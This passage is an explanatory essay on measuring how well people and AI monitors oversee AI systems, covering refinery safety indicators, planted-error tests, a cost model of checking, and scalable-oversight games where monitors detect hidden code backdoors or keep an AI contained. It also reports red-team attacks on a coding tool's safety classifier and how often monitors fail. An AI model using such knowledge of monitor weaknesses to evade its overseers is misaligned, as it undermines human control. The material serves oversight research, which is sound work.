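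In 2010, the industry's trade association, the American Petroleum Institute, published *Recommended Practice 754*, which now sorts indicators into four tiers. Tiers 1 and 2 are lagging indicators that count releases of dangerous material, with the most serious in Tier 1, and are suitable for national public reporting. Tiers 3 and 4 are leading indicators for use inside each facility. In testimony for the institute, Keim gave examples of Tier 4 indicators, including whether staff complete safety training on schedule, whether inspections of critical equipment take place and what they find, and whether emergency crews complete their drills.

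The results since then are encouraging but hard to interpret. According to the American Petroleum Institute's *API Process Safety Event (PSE) Public Reporting*, the rolling average rate at US refineries has fallen by 33% for Tier 1 events and 34% for Tier 2 events since 2012. But the 2012 averages covered only two years, and rates were unusually high in one of them, 2011. The falls since 2015, the first year with full five-year averages, are 26% and 28%. Rates have also levelled off in recent years. There was no comparison group of refineries without the indicators, so we can't tell from the figures how much of the improvement came from measurement rather than from better equipment or the shock of Texas City.

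Public counts of serious events are also a poor measure of safety at a single site. In 2025, 92 refineries reported 77 Tier 1 events, or about 0.84 each. If events occur independently, a refinery with that average will have none in about 43% of years, and one with twice that average will have none in about 19%. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board criticised the standard because, it said, Tier 1 and 2 events would be too few to guide many individual sites and even some companies. It also objected that the standard's requirements for reporting leading indicators were much more limited and ambiguous.

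In October 2022, more than 15 years after making its recommendation, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board finally accepted the standard as a response to it. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2022), the board still regretted that the drafting committee had included no regulators, environmental groups or community leaders.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

When an AI wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, the applicant and the employer may never learn of the mistake. A count of known AI errors could therefore fall because people had stopped looking for them. This is less likely with fires and large leaks at a refinery, which are hard to miss.

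Refineries also resemble one another much more than AI systems do. They handle similar materials with similar equipment, so the industry could agree on what counts as a serious release. A single definition of a serious error would be hard to apply across tumour detection, hiring and software. Refinery equipment can also stay in service for decades, whereas AI software changes often.

The incentives differ too. The explosion cost more than $1.5 billion, and BP paid a $21 million fine, the largest the US workplace safety regulator had ever issued. An employer whose AI wrongly rejects applicants may pay nothing, because the loss falls on the applicants, who may not know why they were rejected. BP neglected the right measurements even though it stood to lose so much, so we shouldn't expect self-interest to produce them in hiring or benefits decisions. The most capable AI systems could cause harm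 on a much larger scale, so the refinery is a closer comparison for their developers.

### When it makes sense not to measure

Some organisations have good reason not to measure their reviewers. Ho told the National Academies workshop that spending on evaluation should match the level of risk, with cheap automated tests for low-risk uses. Suppose an AI tool writes 10,000 summaries of internal meetings a year, 2% contain an error, and each error wastes $5 of someone's time. The errors cost $1,000 a year, so a $24,600 test of the reviewers would not be worthwhile. Nor would reviewing the summaries at $1 each, which would cost $10,000 a year.

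Technical limits can also make human review less important. Anthropic's coding tool can run in a sandbox, an isolated environment that prevents dangerous actions. If an agent can't reach anything valuable, it matters much less whether a tired programmer reads each request. Someone has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, but that may be a better use of money than testing how carefully people review requests.

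Developers can test and improve some of these technical safeguards quickly. During a two-week trial, the safety company Apollo Research attacked the classifier that replaced Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement reached every user of the tool, whereas retraining one team of reviewers would have helped only that team.

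This defence requires some evidence that the stakes are low or that the limits hold. At the workshop, Wallach argued that some information about a potentially significant risk is far better than none. The defence also fails if the organisation tells customers or regulators that human review keeps them safe. A company that relies on a sandbox rather than a reviewer can take the reviewer off its list of safeguards. If it wants to keep the reviewer on the list, it could start by testing the reviewer with ten planted errors, which would take little effort.

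## How can oversight be tracked as AI grows more capable?

A detection rate applies only to the team, AI system and workload for which it was measured. When an organisation upgrades its AI, the old rate can go out of date even if the reviewers stay the same. A better model usually produces more work to review. Its remaining errors are rarer and may be harder to spot, and reviewers have less reason to look for them.

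Suppose that a team reviews 1,000 AI outputs a month, and its employer then switches to a better model that produces four times as many:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs per month | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Share with a defect | 5% | 3% |
| Defective outputs | 50 | 120 |
| Detection rate | 80% | 60% |
| Errors caught | 40 | 72 |
| Escaped errors | 10 | 48 |

The model's error rate fell by two fifths, but almost five times as many errors got past the reviewers. The company has four times the output, 0.6 times the error rate and, because the reviewers are overstretched, twice the miss rate, so the number of missed errors is 4 × 0.6 × 2 = 4.8 times what it was.

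The extra volume added more missed errors than the weaker reviewing did. If the reviewers had still caught 80% of the 120 errors, they would have missed 24. To keep missed errors at ten, they would have needed to catch 110, or about 92%, with a quarter of the time for each output.

As a share of all outputs, escaped errors rose only from 1.0% to 1.2%. The company might reasonably accept that increase if the outputs are replies to people who would otherwise have waited weeks. But if a single escaped error could bring down a live system, the number of errors matters more than the share.

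People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. And as AI agents take on longer tasks, an error can cause damage long after it is made. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* used an AI model to trace the errors in 95 failed runs. In the larger of its two collections, the error typically occurred about a fifth of the way through the run, and the visible failure followed after about another two thirds of the run. Someone who read only the last few steps would usually have missed the cause. But in 72% of the failed runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, so a reviewer who knew where to look would have had a fair chance of catching it.

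### Oversight demand, capacity and achievement

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* offers a framework for following such changes inside AI companies, where AI increasingly does the research. It separates four things:

- Oversight demand is how much oversight the work needs.
- Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, staff time and monitoring tools.
- Oversight achieved is how much actually happens.
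- The oversight gap is demand minus what the company achieves.

A company can have the capacity for oversight without achieving it. For example, it may employ ten people who could find faults in its training code but assign them all to write new code, because reviewing would slow the project down.

Automating research could move the gap in either direction:

| | Could narrow the gap | Could widen the gap |
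|---|---|---|
| Demand | More capable AI may make fewer errors. | AI produces more code, experiments and decisions to review. Faster progress also raises the stakes of each decision. |
| Capacity and achievement | Researchers have more time to review. AI systems leave detailed logs, and people can build better monitoring tools with AI. | Companies may employ fewer researchers. Those who remain may lose touch with the code, or be unable to follow the AI's results. |

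Some entries on the left could easily end up on the right. For example, researchers who no longer write routine code might spend the time they save making models more capable, which would increase demand.

Calculating the gap requires deciding how much oversight is enough, and people disagree about how much delay to accept for more safety. The paper therefore tracks changes in the demand for oversight instead of its absolute level. An organisation that sets its own limit can calculate the gap directly. If the team above tolerates ten escaped errors a month, it needed to catch 40 with the old model and did. With the new model it needed to catch 110 but caught 72, a gap of 38 errors.

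### Four records of oversight in daily work

Four of the paper's 14 measures are the most informative about how people oversee AI in their everyday work. They were designed for AI research, but an insurer or a hospital could adapt them.

A company can track how its researchers divide their working hours. In the paper's hypothetical example, software uses AI to sort what is on a researcher's screen into activities such as designing experiments, prompting an AI system or reviewing its output. The company would then report the mean and median share of time for each activity. These shares are misleading unless someone also counts the outputs. If reviewing grows from 20% to 40% of working hours while AI output quadruples, each output gets half as much review time as before. The software would also miss thinking that researchers do away from their screens, and wouldn't measure how hard they concentrate.

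The defect log described earlier works best on a random sample of outputs, such as code changes, data analyses and records of how someone monitored a training run. For each output, the company notes what kind of human review it had and how much AI helped with that review. It then reports, by severity level, the share of outputs with defects and how long each defect took to find. If the kind of review stays the same and the share of defects rises, the AI's work probably needs more oversight than before.

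Recent outputs in this log look cleaner than they are because their defects have had less time to surface, so a company should compare outputs of the same age. If staff review the riskiest outputs most carefully, those outputs may still have more defects than the ones nobody reviewed, and comparing the two groups could wrongly suggest that review causes defects.

Each time a company makes a high-stakes decision, such as launching a large training run, dividing up its computing power or releasing a model, it could ask the people involved what part AI played. It could ask whether AI suggested the options, supplied the analysis or drafted the memo, whether they adopted its recommendation without much change, and how they oversaw its work. The company could add these questions to the form that people already sign to approve such decisions. The answers would be subjective, and researchers might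 play down the AI's role to protect their reputations. They may also not realise how much the AI shaped a decision if it chose the options they were picking from.

**Permissions.** Finally, a company can list what its AI systems may do, such as changing live code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data, and how much human approval each action needs. This takes little extra work, since anyone who runs AI agents already has to make these choices. But the list records only the policy, and managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them. A company could check a random sample of the agents' actions for the required approval.

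The four records are most useful together. If the permission list stays the same while review time per output falls and more defects reach production, the approvals on the list have probably become a formality. The paper's own example is AI playing a bigger part in high-stakes decisions while its work contains more defects.

All four describe what has already happened, so a company may see the trend only when it is late to act. Planted errors can give an earlier warning. In the paper's version, a company instructs an AI system to misbehave in an isolated copy of the company's workflow, then counts how often its safeguards detect the misbehavior. The paper classes this as a measure of capacity rather than achievement because it shows what the safeguards can do in a test. Planting errors unannounced in live work comes closer to measuring achievement.

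### How checking changes as AI gets more reliable

Better AI might make reviewers careless, or it might leave them overriding advice that they should have taken. Experiments with people have found both.

In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse* explains how people can needlessly override an AI and end up doing worse with it than the AI would alone. It suggests that they do this because they underestimate how good the AI is, trust human judgement more, and want to contribute. Someone who is legally responsible for a decision may also feel that simply agreeing with the machine is not doing the job. The article draws partly on a 2025 paper by Rieger, Onnasch, Roesler and Manzey on why highly reliable decision aids often lead to disappointing results.

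*Leaving money on the table* (2025) tested the effect of reliability directly. Its 127 participants had to tell signals from noise, with and without a diagnostic aid whose reliability varied between participants. With the aid, they always did worse than someone who made the best possible use of it. They fell furthest short when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest, because they did not increase their reliance on it enough in those conditions.

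In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made too little effort, working less hard when the AI's prediction was confident. They also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement. So a reviewer can check less carefully and still override the AI too often.

Overriding the AI too often also does more harm as the AI improves, even if the reviewer's detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, because there are fewer errors to fix and more good outputs to spoil.

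An organisation therefore needs to know how its reviewers behave when the quality of the AI varies. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study whose researchers recommend evaluating people and algorithms together when the AI performs well, moderately and badly.

### Why a good reviewer's detection rate may fall

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how much checking is worthwhile. Suppose that a share *q* of an AI's drafts contain an error. A reviewer who looks steadily takes κ minutes on average to find an error that is there, so the chance of finding it within *V* minutes is 1 − e^(−*V*/κ). Fixing an error costs *R* minutes, and an escaped error costs *c* minutes later on. The checking time that minimises the total cost is:

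*V* = κ ln(*q* / *q*†), where *q*† = κ / (*c* − *R*)

If *q* is below the threshold *q*†, checking isn't worth the time. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, *R* is 10 minutes and *c* is 600 minutes, or ten hours, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. The formulas then give these results for three models:

| AI's error rate | Best checking time | Detection rate | Escaped errors, share of drafts |
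|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, the reviewer saves over 11 minutes a draft, but just as many errors escape. A more accurate AI improves quality only when errors are so rare that checking is no longer worth the reviewer's time. Lijo points out that while the error rate is above that threshold, making drafts easier to check improves quality more than making the AI more accurate. For example, listing a source beside every figure would lower κ and therefore the share of errors that escape.

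The detection rate falls from 92% to 15% even though the reviewer does the right thing at every stage. A manager who saw only that figure would think reviewing had failed. To tell a sensible reduction in reviewing from neglect, the manager also needs to know the AI's error rate and how much harm a missed error does.

Real reviewers don't know *q* exactly. If a reviewer believes the AI is ten times as reliable as it is, and both the believed and the true error rates are above the threshold, the reviewer misses ten times as many errors. In Lijo's example, the reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per draft, but the extra errors make it a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Underestimating the AI by the same factor loses only about seven minutes. For simplicity, the model assumes that each draft has at most one error and that reviewers never raise false alarms. The exact formulas fail if errors are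 easier to find at some points in the search than at others, but even then, too much trust never leads to more checking.

Lijo tested part of this on AI reviewers, so the results are not evidence about people. The reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, received short briefs with nine financial figures from three companies' filings and could look up the figures one at a time. It was told to count each look-up as three minutes lost and each missed error as ten hours lost, so checking all nine figures saved time overall only if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

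When Lijo gave the reviewer the true error rate, it followed this arithmetic in an all-or-nothing way. At 2%, three quarters of the reviews checked nothing, and from 10% upwards all of them checked everything. Lijo then prepared 40 briefs, 12 of which contained a wrong figure, and gave the reviewer different information about them:

| What Lijo told the reviewer | Wrong figures caught, out of 12 |
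|---|---|
| The true error rate, 30% | 12 |
| An error rate of 3% | 3 |
| 3%, with a warning to treat the claim as unverified | 5 |

The reviewer could find the errors. It corrected every error that was revealed by a figure it looked up, and missed only errors it hadn't looked for. The warning hardly helped, because in 26 of the 40 reviews that included it, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

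The experiment covers one model and one kind of task, and the numbers are small, but it shows how a misleading accuracy figure can make a capable reviewer ineffective. A company that tells its human or AI reviewers that a model is 97% accurate should make sure the figure comes from its own work, not from a benchmark.

### When the AI is more capable than its overseer

So far the reviewer could recognise an error by looking hard enough, but that may change as models overtake the people and systems that check them. One proposed solution is to use a trusted AI to check a slightly stronger one. If the stronger model passes, it becomes the trusted checker for the next. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how often this would work.

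They treat oversight as a game that either the overseer or the stronger AI wins, and rate the players with Elo scores, as in chess. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer's chance of winning is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Each model has one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent. An overseer wins 50% of the time against an opponent with an equal rating, and about 9% of the time against one rated 400 points higher. In principle, a model's skill at a game stays flat until the model is capable enough to play, rises with its general ability, and levels off once there is nothing more to learn. The prospects for oversight depend on whether skill as an overseer or skill as an opponent rises faster.

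Engels and colleagues had language models play four games. In Mafia, a party game, villagers try to identify a hidden opponent. In Debate, a judge decides which of two AI debaters is right. In Backdoor Code, a reviewer inspects a program for a deliberately hidden flaw, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to keep an AI contained in a simulated story. General ability helped the overseers more than their opponents in every game except Backdoor Code.

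A chain of oversight succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is the product of the chances for each step. Suppose the final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill as either overseer or opponent. If overseers have a 400-point advantage over opponents of equal ability, a single step succeeds 50% of the time. With an intermediate model halfway between them, each of the two 200-point steps succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time, so the intermediate model helps. Without the overseer's advantage, a single step succeeds 9% of the time, and two steps both succeed 6% of the time.

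Using the curves they fitted to the four games and the best number of steps for each, Engels and colleagues estimate these success rates for a general gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who guessed at random would be right half the time. The rates fall further as the gaps widen.

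These percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. The researchers ran only single games and used fitted curves to estimate the results for whole chains. The overseers were AI models rather than people, the opponents had been told to behave badly, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. The hidden flaws were simpler than real ones, and many would have been obvious to a person. The researchers measured general ability with a public leaderboard based on people's preferences between chatbots, which is an imperfect measure. In real work, a failure at one step could also make failure at the next more likely.

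An organisation could keep a set of real errors from each generation of its AI and have reviewers look for them under the same conditions. If reviewers catch 80% of the errors from one model, 70% from its successor and 60% from the next, the organisation has some warning that they may catch even fewer in later models. The sets would need similar mixes of serious and trivial errors. Otherwise, the decline could come from how the errors were chosen.

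Even rare failures add up if oversight has to succeed repeatedly. If each round has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of at least one failure passes 50% after 69 rounds. With a 10% chance, it takes only seven rounds.

### Should an AI system's freedom depend on measured oversight?

An organisation could let an AI system act with less approval only while its overseers meet set standards. For example, a company might let an agent change live code after a light review, as long as reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors and staff can halt the agent within a minute. If they miss either target, the agent would need full approval again. This would give managers who want the agent to work faster a reason to pay for good reviewers.

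Several proposals include parts of this idea. *The CASE Framework* (2026), a design for governing AI agents in companies, requires organisations to measure the results of override drills, the quality of approvals and whether staff answer escalations on time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes READY, a method that picks the cheapest oversight arrangement that meets a reliability target, then tests that arrangement statistically. Lijo would let a model work unchecked only after enough of its drafts have passed a full audit with no errors.

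Some similar rules already exist. Many airports take screeners off the X-ray machine if they miss too many projected threats, which ties a person's permissions to their detection rate. OpenAI expects its staff to pause an activity if they can't clear a serious alert within 30 minutes. Claude Code can return to manual approval after its classifier blocks several actions, though that rule responds to the agent's actions and not to how well anyone oversees it. The company safety frameworks that *Measuring AI R&D Automation* describes also use thresholds, but for model capabilities. For instance, OpenAI's 2025 framework had a threshold for models that would help each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would.

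*The CASE Framework* also offers a formula for adequate oversight, *H*(*O*) ≥ *H*(*A*) − *H*(*A*|*O*), where *H*(*A*) is the unpredictability of the agents' behaviour and *H*(*O*) is the variety of responses available to the overseers. If *H*(*A*|*O*) has its usual meaning, the unpredictability that remains once we know *O*, the inequality holds for any oversight system, however bad, so it can't serve as a limit. The advice to measure drills and approvals doesn't depend on the formula.

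A limit on the estimated number of serious escaped errors is closer to what the organisation cares about than a limit on the detection rate alone. In the opening example, escaped errors would have more than doubled even if reviewers had kept catching 80% of errors, so a detection-rate limit would not have protected the company. Such a limit could also force reviewers to waste time on an AI that hardly ever errs, as in Lijo's model. A limit on halt time should fall as agents get faster. If halting takes a minute, an agent that takes two actions a minute will take two more before it stops, and a later version that works 100 times faster will take 200.

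Permissions would also change back and forth by chance. Suppose the company plants 50 errors a month and requires 40 catches. A team that actually catches 85% of errors would fail in about 12% of months, and a team that catches only 70% would pass in about 8%. The company could reduce these chance changes by pooling several months, or by requiring more catches to expand permissions than to keep them. But slower rules also take longer to react when oversight really gets worse.

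Once a score controls how fast a product team can work, someone outside the team should choose the planted errors, so that the team can't pick easy ones. If the organisation stops reviewing outputs altogether, it also stops collecting the data that justified stopping. To keep collecting that data, it would have to keep fully checking a random sample, which would also give the reviewers some practice.

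Lijo's rule requires much more evidence when the stakes are high. For the drafts in the earlier example, about 352 clean audits are enough to show, at 95% confidence, that the error rate is below the threshold. If an escaped error caused a loss of 10,000 hours instead of ten, about 360,000 clean audits would be needed. A new version of the model could make much of that evidence obsolete. Track records are therefore a practical basis for freeing an AI system from routine review, unless a single error could be catastrophic.

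*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) raises a different objection, that the decisions reserved for people should stay the same however capable AI becomes. An agent may predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer, but making the decision also means weighing cost, risk and obligations to other people, and the project's owners have to answer for that choice. On this view, a high detection rate would not justify letting an agent decide whether a product's users should bear more risk.

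That is a good argument for keeping such decisions off the list of permissions an AI system can earn. It is weaker for routine work, such as fixing a bug in a way the owners have already approved. *Superintelligent Software Engineering* proposes that people review the decisions and rules that every change must follow, while automated checks compare each change with them. Rules are shorter and far fewer than changes, so a team that can't read 4,000 changes a month might manage 40 rules. The company would then depend on the checks, so it would need to plant some changes that break the rules to find out how many get through.
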